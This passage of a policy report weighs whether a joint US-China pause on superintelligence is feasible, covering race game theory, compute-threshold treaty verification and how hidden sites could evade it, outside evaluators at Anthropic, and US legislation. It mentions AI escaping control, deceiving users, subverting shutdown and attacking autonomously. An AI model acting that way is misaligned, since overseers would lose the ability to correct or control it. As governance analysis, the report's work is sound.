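Katzke and Futerman (2024) take a more promising approach in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from what advocates of an American race already assume, which is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On those assumptions, they argue, a race is extremely dangerous for the states in it. A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack its rival's data centres before the rival finishes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contains a similar warning, that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. A system that can overpower a great power's military could also overpower its own developer if it escaped control.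 Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it might be able to overthrow their own democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. The argument is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would be so powerful. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring only gradual advantages, but that person also has less reason to fear falling behind.

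One of their own examples shows how easily restraint could fail. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, accepting a 10% risk to human survival to avoid a 20% risk of defeat or extinction. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10%.

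All these models treat a state as a single rational actor, but its leaders may have other priorities. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that superintelligence built quickly could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. That would increase the value of winning and raise the threshold for a pause. A president who faces an election in two years might also give little weight to a disaster expected in ten.

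Companies in the same country are easier to restrain, because a government can change their payoffs. In the game above, a penalty worth more than 50 for any company that races would make pausing its best choice whatever its rivals did, even with no risk of catastrophe. No authority can impose such a penalty on the United States or China. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs of a state that believes its survival is at stake. The impossibility argument is therefore much weaker against a national law binding rival companies than against an agreement between great powers.

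### What uncertainty does

The essay argues that a country would need near certainty that its rival was not cheating before it could safely pause AI development. The further secret work advances, the fewer resources it takes to finish, so the suspicion that somebody has already started would grow until everyone felt forced to race. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, similarly expects any arms control agreement to be extremely unstable if the race is tight, because the incentive to break out and the fear that others will do so are both too great.

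The further the risk is above the threshold, the less a side needs to trust its rival. With L at 900 and q at 5%, just above the 4% threshold, pausing is the better choice only if the rival is at least 83% likely to pause. With q at 10%, the rival needs to be only 43% likely to pause. The trust needed also depends on how bad it is to lose, although the threshold does not. If falling behind were worth −100 instead of 0, the 43% would rise to 69%. The author is right that doubt about a rival encourages racing, but a side needs to be nearly certain that its rival will pause only when it considers the danger fairly small or defeat almost unbearable.

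Doubt about the technology has the opposite effect, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states choose between racing, with a 15% chance that the winner loses control, and pausing, with no such chance. A safe win is worth 1, and losing control costs C. The variable σ represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If the rivals are exactly level and the winner takes everything, their formula for a stable mutual pause reduces to

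C ≥ (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) ÷ 0.3 − 1

At σ = 0.1, both sides must think losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At σ = 0.2, about 0.8 times as bad is enough, because cutting corners is less tempting when nobody knows whether it would bring victory.

The trailing side has less reason to pause. Suppose one rival's lead would give it a 73% chance of winning if both made the same choice. At σ = 0.1, the leader would keep a mutual pause once C reached about 0.4, but the trailing rival would do so only at about 2.8, so a mutual pause would not hold at values in between. Roussel and colleagues find that the leader may sometimes pause even though its rival races, an outcome they call "subversion".

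Roussel and colleagues describe the cautious choice as a moratorium, but in their equations two sides that pause can still build superintelligence safely, and one of them wins. The results therefore apply better to a pause that lasts until development is safe than to a ban. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter. The 15% figure is an assumption based loosely on expert surveys. They also argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, but much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including Biden's executive order, which has since been rescinded.

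A third uncertainty is who is ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams that race to build the first AI and can neglect safety to improve their chances. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, they also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another. One possible reason is that a team that sees it is slightly behind knows cutting corners might be enough to win. So inspectors who confirm that a rival has stopped could do some harm if they also reveal how close the race was.

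The impossibility essay's fourth claim therefore holds for uncertainty about a rival's honesty but is doubtful for the other two kinds. The essay tentatively suggests that the United States and China develop advanced AI together, so that no single country could win. In the game above, this would replace the prize of 100 for a lone winner with a shared result. But the two countries would still be building the technology, so this would do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe unless joint development were safer.

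### Whether a pause would backfire

Even if rivals have good reason to stop together, doing so could still be a mistake. In the 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would make AI more dangerous. Belrose (2023) expected poorer alignment research, a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended, and a shift of AI work to countries with laxer rules.

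The first of these objections would apply even if every country joined. Belrose considers alignment and capabilities research almost inseparable, so alignment research may not flourish while capabilities research is paused. As evidence, she points to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments.

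A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* questioned whether larger models were needed. The historical comparison is also weaker now than it was in 2023. In a pause today, researchers would still have the existing frontier models, which Amodei considers a rich source of evidence about what can go wrong. They would miss only the problems that first appear in larger models. This drawback grows with the length of the pause, but it is much smaller than that of having no capable models at all.

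The sudden jump is the compute overhang described earlier. If the largest affordable training run would have grown threefold each year, a two-year halt could end with a ninefold increase in one step. The commenter agreed that stopping briefly and then removing every limit would be dangerous, but said nobody was proposing that. Limits that rise in stages, such as those OpenAI now suggests, would reduce the jump. This objection mostly concerns whether a pause is desirable, and it applies to some designs much more than others.

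Successful safety research would also make a pause harder to sustain, as a commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* noticed, because it lowers the chance of catastrophe and with it the reason to keep pausing. In the game above, with L at 900, reducing that chance from 10% to 3% would raise the expected payoff from racing alone from 0 to 70, more than the 60 from continuing to pause. The rivals would be back in a prisoner's dilemma, with an incentive to be first while superintelligence was still dangerous, so they would need to agree in advance on how to resume.

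Another participant in the debate worried that a pause might never end. The voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 was short, but some moratoriums become indefinite bans. Someone who expects great benefits from AI could therefore support a brief pause and still oppose a general campaign for one. This argument, too, is about whether a pause is desirable, but it may affect feasibility if it keeps potential supporters away.

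Belrose's third objection, that work would move elsewhere, bears most directly on feasibility. If a capable country stays out, the countries that pause face a racing rival and have reason to give up the pause. A partial pause might also hold back the most cautious companies while less cautious ones catch up. The commenter on Belrose's post replied that she had assumed, without argument, that international arms control of a potentially existential threat was impossible. The payoffs partly support the commenter. If every capable country believes that the danger is above its threshold, each has a reason to join, provided it trusts the others to join too. But the payoffs cannot establish that any country believes this.

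## Whether compliance could be checked

Even if rivals would all prefer a joint pause, each needs a way to check that the others have stopped. This checking, called verification, can help without being perfect. In the game described earlier, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, a side does best to pause if it thinks its rival is at least 43% likely to pause too. Inspectors would have to raise each side's estimate to at least 43% and keep it there as the technology changes.

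### Why agreements limit compute

Most proposals limit training compute because, unlike ideas, it leaves physical traces that inspectors can check. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and use a lot of power. The usual unit of measurement is the H100, an Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts continuously.

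Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to print them, and that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Inspectors could therefore monitor new production at a small number of plants, although China is developing its own supply chain.

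*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, uses a threshold for pretraining compute as a substitute for a direct safety requirement. It suggests that an ideal agreement might allow only systems with an approved safety case, but the field does not yet understand safety well enough to write such a rule.

### The thresholds in the main draft

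The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has published the most detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of older models above 10^23 operations, and would monitor runs above 10^22. These limits are strict, since between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025.

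Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored site. This rule supports the limits on training, because 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore reach the monitored range, but reaching the prohibited range would be impractical.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only four named a threshold. Those four thresholds ranged from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

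### From chip registers to whistleblowers

**Chip registration.** Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of the chips in its larger clusters, with their locations and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the installation site.

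No international register of AI chips exists, and chips already sold would be the hardest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Regulators could practise checking compliance with a pause by enforcing export controls on AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established, and describes a newer method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls,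 but regulators could implement it with existing technology.

**Site declarations.** Governments would declare their data centres, and other parties could compare the declarations with satellite images, building permits and electricity records. This works well for large sites. In one test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable, but that smaller ones quickly become hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings. They could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if it actively tried.

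That leaves a large gap. At the chip speed assumed earlier in this report, a site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. To find clusters of between 16 and 10,000 chips, the draft relies mainly on domestic authorities, who can require owners to report them and can examine sales records. Scher and colleagues admit that this may not be enough if a government undermines its own search.

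**Inspections.** Visiting inspectors can count chips, compare them with the register and check that idle ones are switched off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audit would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who defined it considered it not yet feasible. The draft would require inspectors from both the United States and China to attend every monitored training run and approve it in writing beforehand.

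A declared site may have legitimate work, such as running existing models for customers (inference), so inspectors need to know what its chips are doing. With 2025 methods, chips exchange much more data during training than during inference. Limiting the connections between chips could therefore prevent large training runs while still allowing inference.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two further checks. In the first, devices called network taps would record the data passing between chips, and inspectors would compare it with the operator's declared work. In the second, inspectors would rerun part of the declared work on a separate trusted cluster, then use power meters to check whether the declared work accounted for everything the site had done. Engineers could add some versions of both to existing data centres, but both still have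 unsolved technical problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust, but so far it is only a schematic design.

**Chip-based reporting.** Security features built into chips could log what the chips do. Baker and colleagues think this would eventually give inspectors the clearest view, but inspectors would have to trust the manufacturers, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Some of the necessary features are already common. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that developing versions that could withstand attacks by a capable state would take another two to five years, and retrofitting existing chips one or two more. On that schedule, remote monitoring would be ready between late 2028 and late 2032. Less secure versions could be ready within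 months. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or owners would have to switch the chips off.

**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Employees could reveal an undeclared site, which would have no monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement and interviews relatively simple. But neither method works if employees are loyal enough to keep quiet.

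Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: chip features, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They call these layers "largely independent", and independent checks can be reliable together even if each is mediocre. If three layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation and failed independently, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time. The layers that depend on people are probably less independent, since an employee too frightened to report a violation may also lie in an interview.

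An agreement signed today would therefore have to rely mostly on people, paperwork and satellites. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. This favours an agreement that switches chips off over one that restricts their use, because inspectors can confirm that a machine is off far more easily than they can confirm that it is doing only permitted work. But switching chips off would deprive people of AI services that nobody considers dangerous.

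Koopmanschap and Barten leave some of the hardest questions open, including how China and the United States would check each other's domestic enforcement and how they would respond to a violation. They also warn that their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a capability that needs N₀ operations now will need this many after t years:

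N = N₀ ÷ r^t

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^25 operations today, which 10,000 chips could perform in about twelve days. The table shows what happens if efficiency improves threefold or sixfold each year while chips stay the same.

| | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed after two years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Chips needed to finish in twelve days, after two years | about 1,100 | about 280 |
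| Time until 10^24 operations are enough | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Time until 10^22 operations are enough | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

After two years at the faster rate, a training run that broke a 10^25 limit today would be legal even under the draft's 10^24 limit. It would also fit in a site that satellites would probably miss. Faster chips would shrink the site further.

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from a 2024 estimate of historical progress. Actual progress is uneven. The same research credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold improvement, or about two years of progress at once. The sixfold rate in the table is a hypothetical faster case, but the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes faster progress plausible. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*,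 METR estimated the new rate at 1.9 times the one before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. METR's figure describes benchmark scores at one company, so it cannot be converted directly into a rate of efficiency improvement.

AI's contribution to that acceleration creates a second problem for the draft. Scher and colleagues focused on training partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much. If models now do so, inspectors would also have to check what existing models are working on. Scher and colleagues considered this much harder than checking for new training runs and warned that it might become impossible.

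The simplest remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. Under the draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under monitoring and require inspectors to search for smaller sites. Pilz and Heim, whose 2023 figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite, estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

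Another remedy is to slow efficiency gains by restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that if only compute were controlled, progress would continue through better data and algorithms. The draft would prohibit research that advances frontier AI and limit monitored training runs to approved techniques. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to track through interviews and intelligence work. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and that a government could abuse the power to track researchers. Research is also harder to detect than training, because developing a new algorithm doesn't require a power station.

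A limit on what a model can do would not weaken in the same way. OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity, also called pretraining loss, are an attempt at this, since the gains from more efficient training would still show in a model's score. On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Anthropic's measure, like OpenAI's, leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would also require somebody to see scores that companies usually keep secret and that satellites and power meters cannot provide.

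### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, six METR researchers have had company computers, office space and access to internal tools at Anthropic. Employees can speak to them much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The researchers have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

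CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has reached the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

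METR's study of the acceleration at Anthropic, a separate project that ran from mid-August to late October, shows how much such access can achieve. METR compared the company's public risk report from August with a private version, which readers of the public report alone could not have done. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

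Readers cannot fully check METR's conclusions about Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, which readers would need to judge how soon AI could take over AI research. By contrast, METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered an earlier exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

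Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what was driving the acceleration would expose commercially sensitive information and might help others go faster. The concern is reasonable, since a report intended to support a slowdown could speed up rivals. His position also shows how far companies are from accepting a treaty like the draft, which would require them to show inspectors all the code and data for every monitored training run.

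Critics also question whether METR has enough staff and independence. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. An evaluator that depends on a company for access may still hesitate to offend it. Legislation could reduce this problem by requiring companies to grant access and having someone else choose the evaluator.

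### Confirming a voluntary delay

Evaluators could also help answer the simpler question of whether a company that announces a delay has actually delayed anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining from November to January on the grounds that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the run begin.

Some outside evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei announced the delay, and stated in it that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. Because companies risk legal penalties for false statements to investors, even the blog's sceptical author believes that Anthropic postponed something. But the filing cannot show that the company would otherwise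 have been ready to start in November.

The 14-day rule is harder to check because it exempts safety and security work. An auditor would have to know what employees were using the model for and decide which projects counted as safety work. Anthropic currently makes that distinction itself, and some projects could reasonably be classified either way.

Power meters at the company's data centres would do little to verify either promise, because the chips would stay busy with customers' requests and smaller experiments. Evaluators with access to training schedules and usage records could probably check both. Anthropic could not veto their findings, but it might be able to redact the dates if they fell into one of its protected categories.

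## What Washington and Beijing are willing to do

Even if two governments would both benefit from a joint pause and could verify compliance, their leaders may not want one. They may think the danger is small, or care more about winning than about avoiding it. By early December 2026, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but neither had offered to limit how capable its models become.

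The US government's vocabulary makes its position harder to follow. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that official documents would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. So when US officials describe a dialogue with China on superintelligence, they mean AI in general. This report uses the word in its narrower sense, which is close to what the members of Congress who want to ban superintelligence mean by it.

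### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent allied with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would impose a permanent ban and a temporary pause, and create a new regulator.

The ban would apply to developing or deploying an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or one able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This wording comes from the sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains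 or tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. A company could argue that "most domains" excludes its current models, but it would have more trouble arguing that "a broad range" does.

Even under the narrower version, a regulator must decide what counts as a domain. A model that is better than people at programming but worse at managing a building site would come closer to the limit if the regulator treated writing code, finding bugs and testing software as separate domains rather than one. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes lists the need for a legally defensible definition among the bill's main obstacles.

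A second prohibition could affect companies sooner. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Read literally, the deception criterion might cover models already in use. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was not good enough at telling users what kind of work it had done, and a strict regulator might call that deception. The self-modification criterion is aimed at recursive self-improvement, which Casar described as a critical target of the bill.

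Landes reports that the temporary pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. That limit is ten times the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, and it too would become less effective as training became more efficient. The pause would last until a new regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

This condition for ending the pause is administrative, so officials could meet it without any progress on alignment, or a budget dispute could delay it for years. A president who disliked the pause could also try to end it quickly by appointing someone who would write weak rules. The Senate would have some say in the appointment because the regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Trump's cabinet nominees will need at least a few Democratic votes from January, according to NPR's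 *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

The department would take advice from scientists and monitor frontier systems at every stage. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Control over a company's internal use of AI would depend on this monitoring and on the ban on precursors.

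People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being dissolved. These penalties are severe enough to change the incentives of rival American companies, but they would not reach a developer in China. The sponsors would therefore also make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

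Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, are in committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress convenes in January 2027. They said in September that the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won both chambers.

Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but said a more measured approach was necessary.

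Democrats in Congress are also divided over how far to go. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban, and wrote in November that they could not wait until 2027. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked in September for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. A bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders that month to speed up AI oversight bills before Congress, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Agreement is more visible on oversight than on stopping development, and an official who supports testing models may not want to halt their development.

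### The Trump administration's position

Trump has rejected a slowdown. He said at the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and opposed what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. He also said that whoever wins the AI race wins overall, and that the United States was well ahead of China. If he believes this, he has little reason to give up the lead.

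His later remarks were slightly more cautious. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He still opposed any international regulation that would control or stifle it. His position allows safety measures that do not slow companies down, and his administration has chosen such measures.

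In June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for companies to share frontier models with the government before releasing them. On 29 September six technology executives signed a White House accord with him that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. An auditor could discover that a company was ignoring its own safety rules. But the accord is voluntary, so the government could not use it to make the company stop.

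The administration is willing to impose binding limits on China's access to computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. Four days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. By his reasoning, slowing American companies would be a safety risk.

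### The midterms and the veto

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November, taking seven Senate seats from Republicans. From January, they will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes. Their committees can investigate companies without the president's agreement, but they cannot easily pass a law he opposes.

Democrats and allied independents had 54 Senate seats the morning after the election, with two races uncalled, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). The table shows how many Republicans a bill would need if all 100 senators voted and those 54 senators supported it.

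| Step in the Senate | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill once debate has ended | 51 | 0 |
| End debate, if opponents try to block a vote | 60 | 6 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 13 |

Overriding a veto would also take 290 votes in the House if every member voted. Democrats had won 228 seats at the same point, with 68 races uncalled. Landes notes that Democrats may not unite behind a bill with 20-year prison sentences.

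Trump said shortly before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but he also said that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Some bills, including the 12 annual spending bills, give Democrats bargaining power because the government cannot run without them. A modest rule, such as compulsory testing, could become part of such a deal. A ban or a general pause would require Trump to give up something he has repeatedly said he wants, and he remains in office until January 2029.

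### Data centres and public opinion

Frustration with the cost of living and perceived corruption defined the election campaign, according to NPR, and The Indian Express also mentions the war with Iran. So a Democratic majority is weak evidence that voters want frontier AI development to stop. Potential presidential candidates have published AI plans, though, which suggests they expect the subject to matter in 2028.

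Voters voted directly on data centres in about 45 local ballot measures, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to figures from the technology site Tom's Hardware that Landes cites. The exact success rate is unclear because these counts are approximate and second-hand, and some of the 45 measures may not have been restrictive. Still, the results show that opponents of data centres can win local votes in many places.

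The main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, which apply to any data centre, whether or not it is used for AI. A town that rejects a data centre does not stop a company from training the same model elsewhere, and a company that paid for its own power supply might satisfy many of the people who voted against the project. The White House has already obtained voluntary promises from companies on power supply and infrastructure costs. If those promises work, they could weaken local opposition without slowing frontier AI.

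The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), proposed in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The halt would limit the growth of computing power and give the industry a reason to accept safety legislation. But it would not pause work on frontier models, because companies could continue training in their existing data centres.

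Opinion surveys can also blur these distinctions. "Should companies slow down until AI is safe?" mentions a benefit but no drawback. Support would probably fall if the question added that medical discoveries might come later, and it could fall further if respondents were told to assume that China would continue. Asking about a joint pause with inspections might regain some of that support. Politicians on both sides already argue in these terms. Sanders says it doesn't take a genius to say "slow it down", while Trump talks about winning. Casar stresses that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs, presumably because he expects to be asked about the drawbacks.

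Majority support for a pause may have little political effect if few supporters would change their vote over it. Suppose 60% of voters in a district favour a pause and 30% oppose it, but only 2% of supporters would switch candidates over it, compared with 10% of opponents. A candidate who backed the pause would gain 1.2% of voters and lose 3%. These percentages are invented, but the pattern is plausible when the costs fall on a few companies and workers while the benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that most people rarely think about. An accident could quickly make supporters care more.

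### From the September summit to Shenzhen

A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said on 24 September that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Because the dialogue began within trade negotiations, it has an established schedule, but disputes over tariffs and chips could disrupt it.

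At their Washington summit that week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term for the technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

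An incident channel could be useful even while both countries race to develop AI. If an AI agent launched an attack on its own, the country it came from could warn the other before anyone mistook the attack for an act of war. The channel would not reveal whether either side was secretly training a larger model, so it would do little to support a coordinated pause.

In October experts met at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, to discuss practical ways to run the dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). In a speech the following month, Bessent said the governments were establishing the incident channel and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Shared tests could later help define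 a threshold for a pause, although Bessent did not suggest using them that way. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session by November as planned.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part. He said competition over AI would continue. VOA reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they would still have to decide what counts as a major operation.

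The military understanding restricts one use of AI but not its development, so a country could keep it while training models as fast as it liked. It may still matter for a later agreement, because defining "human involvement" together would give the two governments some practice in writing rules about AI. But an unwritten promise with no inspections is much easier to make than the commitments a pause would require.

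### Whether China has an interest in a limit

In Shenzhen, Xi asked the two countries to work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the state news agency's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's official account of the meeting also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. These statements are friendlier to joint safety work than Trump's are to regulation, but Xi did not propose a limit on capability or speed in those remarks.

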